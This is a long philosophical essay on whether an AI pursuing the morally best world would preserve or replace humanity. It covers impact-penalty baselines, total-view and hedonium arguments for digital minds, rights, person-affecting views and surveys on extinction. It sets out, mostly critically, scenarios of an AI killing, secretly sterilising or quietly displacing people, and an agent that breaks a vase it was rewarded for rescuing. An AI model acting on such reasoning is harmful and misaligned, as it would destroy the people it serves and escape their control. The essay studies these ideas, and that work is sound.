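An AI that is penalised for changing the world has to compare its effects with a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects which of the four forms of preservation people get. The obvious baseline is the world as it was when somebody switched the AI on. Krakovna's team tried this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish past the agent to a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would have changed the world. If an AI applied the same baseline to a civilisation, people would get a protected Earth, but the AI would have a reason to stop them from dying, having children or changing their minds.

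Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. The dish then reaches the customer, and people can go on changing their own society. But the team found a different fault when it rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have without the agent. An AI with this baseline that prevented a nuclear war might similarly have a reason to let another one happen.

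Turner's method compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Krakovna's team found that relative reachability avoided both faults when it used the same comparison. Once an agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe.

| Baseline | What the AI tries to keep | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The world at switch-on | Everything as it was on one day | It prevents people from changing anything |
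| The world if the AI had never acted | The course people would have taken alone | It undoes its own good deeds |
| The world if the AI does nothing from now on | Whatever exists at the moment | It accepts the results of its earlier mistakes |

The third baseline is the most practical, but it changes every time the AI acts. If an accident killed half of humanity, the AI would then compare its actions with a world of four billion people and would have no reason to make up for the loss. If it had taken control of every government yesterday, doing nothing today would leave it in control, and handing power back would count as a change.

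## The moral case for replacing humanity

An AI trying to bring about the morally best world would have to decide whether that world included people. Some philosophers think the best world might not include them. They can grant that human lives are good and still argue that other beings could make better use of the same matter and energy.

### The argument

The simplest version has three premises:

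1. Wellbeing counts equally wherever it occurs, whether in a brain or in a computer.
2. Digital minds could have far more wellbeing than humans for each unit of resources.
3. An agent ought to bring about the best outcome it can, and the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing.

It follows that a superintelligence ought to spend all its resources on digital minds, unless keeping humans would somehow benefit those minds. The second half of the third premise is the total view. If n beings ever live, and w₁ is the lifetime wellbeing of one, w₂ that of another, and so on, the value of the outcome is

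V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Suppose an AI has a fixed budget B, and each being costs c and has wellbeing w. The budget supports B ÷ c beings, so

V = B × w ÷ c.

Since B is the same whoever receives it, everything depends on w ÷ c, the wellbeing that each unit of resources buys.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies run on would then support 960 billion digital minds. If a year of life is worth as much to a digital mind as to a human, the digital minds would get 120 times as much value from the same energy.

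The digital lives would not have to be as good as ours. If each were worth a fiftieth of a human life, together they would still produce 19.2 billion points a year. On the total view, a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

On the total view, killing everyone would count against replacement only because of the wellbeing lost. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, their deaths would lose 320 billion points, which the digital minds would make up in four months. Many people would say that killing people wrongs them in a way no amount of later happiness can make up for, but under the total view there is no such wrong.

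### Why digital minds might have more wellbeing

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", which gains more from each sacrifice other people make than they lose by making it. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They list nine ways digital minds might qualify, including a low cost of living.

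Digital minds could also feel more intense pleasure than humans do. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. The designers of a digital mind could make its pleasures as intense as the worst human pain, and could leave out boredom, which makes people tire of good things.

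If wellbeing is getting what one wants, designers could make minds that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would not count such an odd desire towards wellbeing, but designers could choose ordinary ones, such as desires for friendship and knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. If wellbeing consists in achievement or wisdom, a digital mind could have more of those too. Premise 2 therefore doesn't depend on any one theory of wellbeing.

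It would also be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most wellbeing for the resources they use. An AI should make vast numbers of tiny minds if wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, and a few giant ones if it grows faster.

Running a mind faster adds less to total welfare than one might expect, because a mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware. But a single fast mind could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and so benefit from as many resources as a large population. Even someone who cared only about beings that already exist might owe such a mind a great deal once it existed.

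Ordinary ideas of fairness could also cause trouble. Suppose governments pay each of eight billion people $10,000 a year, and 792 billion digital minds then acquire an equal claim on the same fund. Everyone would get $100, which might be enough to run a digital mind but would leave a human to starve. With equal votes, the digital majority could also rewrite property law. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair, because people would accept similar limits on their own reproduction. Societies would surely restrict a machine that let anyone turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

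### Hedonium and the Milky Way

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, describes an AI that fills the universe with it, taking every shortcut that its definition of pleasure allows. The AI might simulate only the brain's reward circuits and leave out memory, the senses and language. It might look up the results of common computations in a table instead of performing them, or have many minds share most of their machinery. It would have little reason to simulate complete human minds, and even less to feed human bodies.

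Bostrom is reluctant to accept humanity's replacement even if hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, is correct. In *Superintelligence*, he suggests keeping a reserve for humans and other animals, perhaps the Milky Way, and turning everything else into hedonium. A hundred billion galaxies would still produce pleasure, so he considers the result nearly as good "in fractional terms" as converting everything.

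Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the other galaxies are irrelevant, because they are the same under both plans. Let U be the value of the hedonium elsewhere, H the value of hedonium in the Milky Way, and h the value of the reserve. Choosing the reserve loses

(U + H) − (U + h) = H − h,

however large U is. In his illustration, Bostrom would be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares the fractional defence to excusing a murder on the ground that more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but doubts that someone who acts on it is giving much weight to morality.

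The objection succeeds against anyone certain that hedonism is true. The reserve is easier to defend as a hedge for someone who is unsure, or as a bargain between people who disagree.

### Killing people in order to replace them

Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Philosophers have long criticised it because it implies that anyone who could painlessly kill everybody should do so, an objection known as the world destruction argument. Knutsson (2017), in a paper later published in *Inquiry*, replies that this objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which has equally alarming implications because it adds up happiness and subtracts suffering.

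Suppose a world contains 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, and an AI could kill everyone and create new beings with 30 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The new world would be better under traditional utilitarianism, because happiness minus suffering would rise from 6 to 20, but worse under negative utilitarianism, because suffering would rise from 4 to 10. In a case that Knutsson calls Suboptimal Paradise, nobody suffers, yet traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right for the AI to kill the inhabitants if it could replace them with beings who had slightly more wellbeing in total.

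A utilitarian could answer that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. Knutsson agrees that people have strong practical reasons to compromise with others, but a superintelligence is the agent most likely to face a case where those reasons fail. An AI with utilitarian values might use people as raw material, or kill them because they obstructed its plans. Still, Knutsson finds it plausible that building such an AI carefully and peacefully would be best even by utilitarian standards, since a mistake could lose vast amounts of wellbeing.

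Another possible answer is that a good utilitarian should develop a firm disposition not to kill. According to Knutsson, this answer still allows that killing everyone might be the right act. If the stakes were high enough, it would probably be best for at least someone, such as a president, to be willing to do it.

Knutsson compares two theories and sympathises more with the negative one, since he doubts that positive wellbeing exists. But his cases give a strong reason to doubt premise 3. Someone can think that a world of happier beings would be better and still deny that anyone may kill to create it.

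### Replacement without killing

In a 2017 *Bioethics* article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller argues that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, humanity should let itself die out, without any killing, and leave its resources to them. He would not force anyone to take part or forbid people to have children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

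Shiller's argument begins with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving future generations a much worse world, even though our choices affect who is born, so the people who suffered would otherwise never have existed. Shiller infers that we also have a reason to make the future much better when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He sees no principled way to accept one duty and reject the other. A choice that determines who will exist can't make any particular future person better or worse off, so both duties must be about how well off future beings are, whoever they turn out to be.

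He then considers reasons to keep humans. If struggle makes life more meaningful, designers could give artificial beings exactly as much of it as is good for them. Even if medicine could remove our faults, our bodies would still need food and land that could support many more artificial beings. If humans make the world more diverse, a "token number" living in small communities would be enough to preserve that diversity. This is closest to the small population among the four forms of preservation, though its members need not be captives.

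Shiller's argument is weakest where he assumes that we would lose little by being replaced. People who hoped that their languages, religions and families would continue might live out their lives in comfort and still feel that they had lost almost everything they cared about. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own race or sex, but even if he is right, these people would still feel the loss.

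Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests how artificial beings might reduce this loss. He thinks our lives can be more meaningful if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could live those lives. This is a reason to create such beings, but it doesn't require people to stop having children.

Shiller accepts that readers may find his conclusion so implausible that they reject one of his assumptions instead, and he asks them to say which. They might deny that anyone can create artificial minds, that anything could replace what is valuable about humans, or that we owe much to future generations. Shiller explicitly rules out removing people against their will, so a superintelligence could not use his argument to justify doing so.

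### Ending life to prevent suffering

The total view could also favour a world with nobody in it. If every possible life contains more suffering than happiness, every w in the sum is negative, so the highest possible total is zero, reached when nobody exists. Haggstrom thinks lives could be this bad even though most people say they are happy, because evolution might have made us overestimate our happiness.

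In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that reaches a similar conclusion out of kindness. It respects human values and understands people better than they understand themselves. It discovers that they suffer much more than they realise, and that an "existence bias" makes them cling to life anyway. It also notices that people treat helping someone in pain as more urgent than making a contented person happier, and infers that preventing suffering is the higher value. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence on Earth.

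Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Anti-natalists usually want people to stop having children and do not call for anyone's death, but Metzinger expects that humanity would go to war with an AI that held this view. He presents the scenario as an ethical thought experiment, not a prediction. He also accepts that the scenario's claim about how much people suffer might be false, or that an AI might make it false by changing how human brains work, though wild animals might still suffer.

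An AI that agreed with Metzinger would probably not replace us with digital minds. He has long called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness because people might make many copies of a mind that suffers. On his view, computers' capacity to hold enormous numbers of minds is a reason for alarm.

Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, doubts that there is one correct way to teach an AI ethics. An AI that inferred people's values from their choices would never find an existence bias, because it would treat their choice to go on living as evidence of what they valued. An AI that tried to work out what people would want after more reflection might find such a bias, depending on what its makers counted as reflection. Gloor also thinks Metzinger's scenario leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. His doubt about teaching ethics also applies to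 an AI that announces that the universe should become hedonium, since its conclusion might reflect how its makers defined ethics more than what is right.

### Who wants a successor

The best-known successionists rarely base their case on total wellbeing. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the AI training method reinforcement learning, has argued since 2023 that digital intelligence will eventually succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Like Moravec, he invites people to think of the machines as their offspring.

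Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the effective accelerationism movement, argues from physics that life and intelligence tend to spread and capture more energy, and he wants to speed this up. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a press report that a website promoting the movement declared, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." This expresses indifference about whether humans or machines carry intelligence forward, rather than a desire for people to die.

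Daniel Faggella, an AI commentator and entrepreneur, hopes for what he calls a worthy successor, a posthuman intelligence so valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. He thinks a superintelligence would have to meet certain conditions to qualify, such as being conscious and continuing to develop.

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is closer to the total view. In a passage that Knutsson translates, Tännsjö hopes that genetically improved people and then AIs will replace us, and imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may mean a peaceful, gradual replacement. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça are much more cautious. They hold that humanity has intrinsic value and should survive, and consider artificial successors as a way to carry on human values if extinction became unavoidable.

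Bostrom (2024) doubts that humans should always come first, though he doesn't call for replacing them. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he suggests that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be "objectionable and unwise", because the universe may contain other powerful beings whose norms a superintelligence ought to respect.

These positions differ most over what would count as failure. If all that matters is that intelligence spreads, an unconscious machine that filled the galaxy could be a success. *Should The Future Be Human?* asks for successors that are conscious, care about things like art and philosophy, and are distinct individuals rather than parts of a hive mind. It also says they would be much more acceptable if they did not replace us by force.

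### If an AI ranked humans as humans rank animals

One critic argued in 2026 that an AI could come to favour replacement by generalising from ordinary human morality. Many people want AI systems to extend moral concern to animals and perhaps machines. Most of them also think that a human matters more than a dog, and defend this by citing people's greater intelligence or richer emotional lives. An AI that learned both views might conclude that beings with still more of these qualities matter more than humans.

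Shulman and Bostrom call a being with higher moral status than a human a "super-patient". An AI would not have to dislike people to replace them with super-patients. One critic observes that engineers planning a hydroelectric dam don't count the harm to the squirrels in the valley, and an AI might disregard harm to people in much the same way. It could give sensible answers to everyday moral questions, such as how much to spend on a hospital, so its makers might not notice a problem until it had to choose between humans and the beings it ranked above them.

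A possible defence is that every being above a certain threshold counts equally. The critic answers that the AI might then create as many beings as possible just above the threshold. The AI would also need to decide how to count minds that merge and later split.

The argument assumes that the AI would adopt the way most people rank animals. It might instead learn from critics of that ranking, or from history. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people have used claims of superior status to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. An AI that took this seriously might decide that powerful beings should protect weaker ones. But even if it counted everyone's interests equally, digital minds could still outweigh humans by being more numerous. The critic concludes that developers should commit an AI specifically to humanity's survival, much as a nation is committed to defending its own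 people.

### Whether the wellbeing would be real

Premise 2 assumes that digital minds would have experiences. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a system can be conscious if it performs the right kind of computation, whatever it is made of, but they think it is not obvious whether present or near-future AI systems are conscious to any degree. Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know whether a machine was conscious.

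An AI that simply maximised the expected sum of wellbeing would need only a little confidence that digital minds are conscious to replace us. If p is the probability that they are conscious, the digital minds in the earlier example would produce an expected p × 960 billion points a year, which is more than humanity's 8 billion if p is greater than 1/120, or about 0.8%. An AI that put the probability at 1% would therefore replace everyone, even though it thought there was a 99% chance that nobody would be left to experience anything.

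But the AI could investigate consciousness first. Bostrom and Shulman note that total views are "not impatient", since wellbeing counts just as much if it comes later. On Ord's figures, each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so a thousand years of research would lose one part in five million. Even on the total view, the research would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of avoiding a worthless universe by more than one in five million. The AI might lose even less by sending probes to claim distant galaxies and deciding later what to build there. A careful AI would therefore have a strong reason not to replace humanity quickly, unless it became confident that digital minds were conscious.

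An AI looking for the most efficient source of pleasure would also face the optimizer's curse. The design that seems to produce the most pleasure per watt is likely to be one that the AI's theory of consciousness overrates. Hedonium is especially risky because each shortcut that makes it more efficient removes something that might be necessary for experience. For example, the AI might replace a computation with a table of stored answers. If looking up an answer involves no experience, a small mistake in the definition of pleasure could leave entire galaxies without any pleasure.

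Even if digital minds are conscious, it is hard to compare their wellbeing with ours. The standard theory of choice represents a mind's preferences with numbers based on which gambles it would accept. Multiplying the numbers by a thousand changes none of its choices, so its choices can't show that its desires are a thousand times stronger than a human's. An AI could give every mind's preferences equal weight, but then something as simple as a digital thermostat might count as much as a person. Shulman and Bostrom also consider weighting preferences by bargaining power, which they think comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

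The AI would also have to decide how to count copies. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. If identical experiences count only once, 960 billion copies of one happy life are worth no more than a single such life, and far less than the lives of eight billion different people. An AI could make each digital mind slightly different, but it would still have to decide how much difference was enough for them to count separately. The figure of 120 to one therefore depends on philosophical judgements as well as on how much energy a computer uses.

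### Moral uncertainty and the price of sharing

An AI unsure whether the total view is correct might divide resources between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They estimate that the split is about 99.99% as good as the best option on the total view, and perhaps more than 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human point of view.

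The 90% figure is plausible because the reachable universe is so large. If all its stars shone like the Sun, their combined power would be about 10³⁴ times what humanity uses now. If people value every tenfold increase in resources equally, receiving everything would give them 34 such increases and receiving 0.01% would give them 30, which is 88% as good.

Suppose the AI scores each policy from 0 to 1 on both views, uses Shulman and Bostrom's figures for the split, and thinks the two views equally likely to be right. If digital minds are 120 times as efficient as humans, the scores are as follows.

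| Policy | Total view | Human point of view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.008 | 1 | 0.504 |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

With these scores, the split is the best policy if the AI's credence in the total view is between about 9% and 99.99%. The AI would leave humans with nothing only if it were almost certain of the total view.

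An AI that compared moral views directly by the number of lives at stake would give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if it thought the total view was almost certainly false. Bostrom estimates that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives, so setting aside 0.01% of its resources for existing humans would mean 10⁵⁴ fewer lives. If the total view had only one chance in a billion of being right, the expected loss would still be 10⁴⁵ lives, far more than the eight billion that sharing would save. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set something aside for humans, but philosophers have not agreed on how to compare what is at stake on different moral theories.

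Humans could do very well with even a small share of the universe. On Ord's figures, 0.01% of the reachable universe is about 1.5 million galaxies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares, and think the case is weaker for larger ones. Everyone should at least have a fantastically good life. Each person might also receive a quadrillionth of all resources, which for eight billion people adds up to 0.0008%. Humanity might even control as much as 10%. On the total view, it doesn't matter where wellbeing occurs, so digital minds could take distant galaxies and leave Earth alone. A comment on HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce's website, describes a similar scenario in which hedonium surrounds the region where other beings live. According to the comment, negative utilitarians could accept this if nobody created any more suffering.

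The agreement might be hard to maintain once the super-beneficiaries existed. They could use humanity's 0.01% more efficiently than humans could, so the argument for giving them the rest would apply to that share too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing a large majority of digital minds to want to protect the human share. They worry that it might be wrong to design minds to consent, but point out that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An AI that was certain of the total view would have no moral reason to make digital minds generous to humans, unless it needed human cooperation to create them.

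## What is owed to people who already exist

People killed to make room for happier beings would have a complaint that the total view leaves out. The complaint might be that the killing violated their rights, that they did not consent, or that all the benefits went to someone else.

### Rights, consent and compensation

A right not to be killed limits what others may do to bring about a good result. A surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. An AI that respected such limits would choose the best world it could reach without killing anyone, even if killing people would lead to a better one.

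Many philosophers think a right can be overridden when enough is at stake. They might let a government shoot down a hijacked airliner with 200 people aboard if it would otherwise kill 100,000 on the ground. This view could endanger humanity if it also applies to digital minds that an AI could create. If a million lives are enough to outweigh one person's right, eight quadrillion digital lives would outweigh the rights of all eight billion people, and the universe may have room for vastly more than that. But the people on the ground already exist and will die unless somebody acts, whereas nobody dies if an AI never creates the digital minds. Rights therefore protect people reliably only if an AI may not treat a mind's never existing as a loss that can outweigh those rights.

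People can waive their rights. A patient who agrees to an operation has no complaint against the surgeon for cutting her, provided she understood what she was agreeing to and was free to refuse. Other people can't waive her rights for her by outvoting her. If 99% of humanity voted to make way for digital minds, 80 million people would have refused, and roughly two billion children are too young for their agreement to count. An AI's powers of persuasion also make consent harder to trust. A superintelligent AI whose goal was to count sand, for example, would use whichever arguments got tourists to leave the beach, whether or not they were true.

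Someone who causes a loss can sometimes compensate for it. If a city floods a valley to make a reservoir and gives each family a better house elsewhere, the families may have little to complain about. Some economists count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Killing people to replace them fails even this lenient test, because the dead can't be compensated.

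In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made a more general objection to adding up gains and losses. A person can sensibly accept 10 units of pain at the dentist now to avoid 30 next year, because they would feel both. Utilitarians reason about society in the same way, as though everyone's gains and losses belonged to a single person. If Anna loses 10 and Ben gains 12, the sum rises by 2, but nobody is 2 better off. Rawls concluded that summing wellbeing ignores what philosophers now call the separateness of persons.

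A utilitarian can reply that counting everyone equally is a way of taking each person seriously. Someone who refused to add up benefits to different people would also find it hard to explain why a lifeboat should pick up five swimmers instead of one. Rawls's objection would protect digital minds too, once they existed, so it would rule out starving either humans or digital minds to benefit the other group. The objection counts against killing people to make room for new beings, but it doesn't settle how to share resources between humans and existing digital minds.

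### The person-affecting view

On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist whichever choice is made. The view grew out of Narveson's argument in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that utilitarians have no duty to produce as many happy children as possible.

He imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join them. Suppose there are a million Fervians with a happiness of 5 and a million Martians with a happiness of 9. The average in Fervia will rise from 5 to 7 only because the group has changed, and no Fervian will be any happier. An AI that promised to make Earth's population happier by replacing it would be misleading in the same way, and the original population would be dead.

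Narveson thinks parents make the king's mistake if they claim to have increased happiness by having a happy child. The child is happy, but not happier than before, because the child didn't exist before. He holds that a moral reason to act must come from a gain or loss to some particular person, and here nobody has gained. He points out that the duty to keep promises doesn't oblige people to make as many as they can. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had said that he would prefer a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy ones, a preference Narveson regards as a matter of taste.

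In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasts Narveson's person-affecting view with an impersonal principle, under which people should simply increase happiness. The happiness of enough digital minds outweighs the deaths of eight billion people under the impersonal principle, but on Narveson's view, creating those minds is not a benefit that could offset any of the deaths.

Narveson later said that people are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality. He shares it and thinks it is the most common intuition on the subject. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, he has also argued that one exact version of it is false. Suppose creating a woman with a happiness of 5 leaves the world exactly as good as not creating her, and so does creating her with a happiness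 of 6. The two worlds that contain her are then equally good, even though she is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off. A defender of neutrality can avoid this by claiming instead that nobody has a duty to create her.

Taken literally, the person-affecting view also gives no reason to object to an AI that filled a galaxy with minds in agony, because none of them would exist if the AI had chosen otherwise. Narveson avoids this result by arguing that a couple break a duty to prevent misery if they have a child they knew would be miserable, but break no duty to make their child happy if they have none. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the same asymmetry, on which there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that won't be worth living, but no reason to create one just because it would be worth living. An AI that accepted this would avoid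 making digital minds that suffer, and would have no moral reason to replace anyone with happy digital minds.

### The non-identity problem

Parfit found that the person-affecting view fails when applied to people who are not yet born. A slight change in when a couple conceive changes which child they have, so any large policy soon changes who exists. He asked how many people could claim they would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

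In one of Derek Parfit's examples, a community must choose whether to conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the people who live in the bad times would never have existed if the community had conserved, because different couples would have met and had different children. If their lives are still worth living, the choice has not made any of them worse off. On the person-affecting view, the choice is therefore not wrong, which most philosophers consider absurd. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

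An AI could exploit this gap by leaving everyone now alive free and comfortable and raising only later generations in captivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar case on a smaller scale, from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. Without the contract they would have had a different child or none, so if the slave's life is worth living, the contract has not made the slave worse off. The same would be true of everyone an AI bred for captivity, so the person-affecting view gives these later generations almost no protection, although it strongly protects people who are already alive.

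A few philosophers accept this conclusion. David Boonin argues that people condemn such choices out of habit, because a low quality of life usually means that somebody has made someone worse off, and they overlook that here it doesn't. The encyclopedia responds that people who have Parfit's point clearly in mind still think the community was wrong to use up its resources.

Others say that a choice can wrong people without making them worse off. The slave child has a right to freedom, and the parents arranged for someone to violate it. This reply supports humanity's case, because people born captive in 2200 would have the same rights as anyone else, however they came to exist. It is harder to apply to the natural resources example, because it is not obvious that anyone has a right to a better life than the only one they could have had.

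Another possible principle is that if one of two people is going to exist, it is better for the happier one to exist. This explains why the community should conserve, and because it compares equal numbers of people, it doesn't oblige anyone to have more children. But if digital minds would be happier than human children, an AI that accepted this principle could spare everyone alive and still think it better for a digital mind to exist in place of each child those people would have had. Shiller's case for letting humanity die out relies on a similar idea.

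Parfit eventually suggested combining the two approaches. Under his proposal, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. He didn't say how much weight each should have. A superintelligence would need to know the weights, because they could determine whether there should be any more human generations.

### Dying out and no longer existing

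The arguments so far concern both how people come to an end and what exists afterwards. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The difference is roughly that between dying and being dead, and a person can dread one without dreading the other.

Views about extinction fall into three families, which differ on how good or bad Being Extinct would be. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct involves suffering and early deaths. Further-loss views hold that the absence of people afterwards is bad as well, because it means no more happiness, science or friendship. Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, perhaps because there would be no more human suffering. Most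 pro-extinctionists still condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children.

The three families of views differ most clearly over the last few deaths in a catastrophe. Nearly everyone agrees that things get worse as the toll rises towards 100%. On an equivalence view, the last death is about as bad as the one before. On a further-loss view, it is vastly worse, and on a pro-extinctionist view, the world improves once nobody is left. The classification doesn't depend on Torres's other arguments about superintelligence and extinction. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) thinks those arguments need correcting at several points.

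People who hold further-loss views are often the most alarmed about extinction, but not all of these views favour keeping humans. The total view is one of them, and an AI that accepted it would see no further loss if digital minds supplied the missing wellbeing. Torres also points out that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about the best future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. If digital minds qualified, they could replace every living person without causing human extinction in this sense. An AI told to prevent human extinction would need to know which meaning its makers intended.

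### How people judge extinction

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, and expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that expectation in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

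Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last then said whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying was greater than the difference between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues describe people who thought the second difference was greater as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Only a further-loss view easily explains why the deaths of the final 20% should matter more than the deaths of the first 80%.

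The main study randomly divided 1,251 British participants among five versions of the question. One was the plain version. In a second, the victims were zebras, and in a third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The last said that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression, and that even after losing 80% of its people it would eventually recover and reach that future. The team repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the plain and very good future versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause.

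| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Each percentage is the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. Most people's first reaction was the one Parfit predicted. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims, because more of them found extinction uniquely bad when nobody died or the victims were animals. The sterilisation result is the least secure because the increase among Americans was not statistically significant.

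Describing the future as very good more than tripled the share in both samples of the public. This version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version didn't mention, so the happiness of the future may not explain the whole increase. Some participants may have cared about the good future because it would be happy, and others because it would be human. Only the first group would have any reason to be content with digital minds, and we can't tell from the experiments how large that group is, because none of the versions included a successor to humanity.

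More recent surveys suggest that few people hold a pure equivalence view. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within about a century would be bad. Between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. American participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average considered even a painless one bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

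An AI trying to learn ethics from people's answers could therefore adopt either an equivalence view or a further-loss view, depending on the question's wording, though none of this shows which view is correct.

### Three ways humanity could end

Suppose an AI kills everyone painlessly in their sleep and gives their resources to happier digital minds. It has violated everyone's right to life, nobody has consented, and nobody is left to compensate. The killing is also wrong on the person-affecting view, as long as death is bad for the person who dies. Epicurus denied that it is, arguing that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. Most philosophers reply that death harms people by taking away the good years they would have had. Even if Epicurus was right, rights and consent would still count against the killing, because both concern who may decide about a person's life. They would also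 count against an AI that killed people after scanning their brains, even if the copies turned out to be the same people.

Suppose the AI secretly releases a virus that makes everyone sterile but does no other harm. It then looks after people generously until the last of them dies, about 120 years later. By acting without their consent, it has violated their right to decide what happens to their bodies and whether to have children. Whether it has adequately compensated them is less clear. Someone who never wanted children might gladly accept excellent health and an extra 30 years of life in exchange, while someone who wanted them more than anything might find no compensation sufficient.

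On the person-affecting view, children who never exist have lost nothing, so the case against sterilisation depends entirely on what it does to people already alive. It may harm them a great deal, because they would see schools close and know that nobody would continue their work or remember them. Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, accepts that creating some might be justified if it spared the final generations enough misery. But an AI with good enough drugs or companions might prevent that misery. The person-affecting objection would then be weaker, though sterilisation would still violate people's rights.

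Finally, suppose the AI forces nobody to do anything. It takes over farming, medicine, research and government because it does them better, and people enjoy the leisure. They find machine companions easier to live with than other people, and have fewer children. If women have 1.5 children each on average, and about 2.1 are needed to keep the population steady, each generation is about 71% as large as the last. Eight billion people become about 280 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. If births never recover, humanity eventually disappears, and the AI uses what people leave behind.

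| Ground | Sudden killing | Forced sterilisation | Voluntary fall in births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Rule it out | Rule it out | No objection unless the AI coerces or deceives people |
| Consent | Nobody gave it | Nobody gave it | Each couple chose their own family size, but nobody chose the end of humanity |
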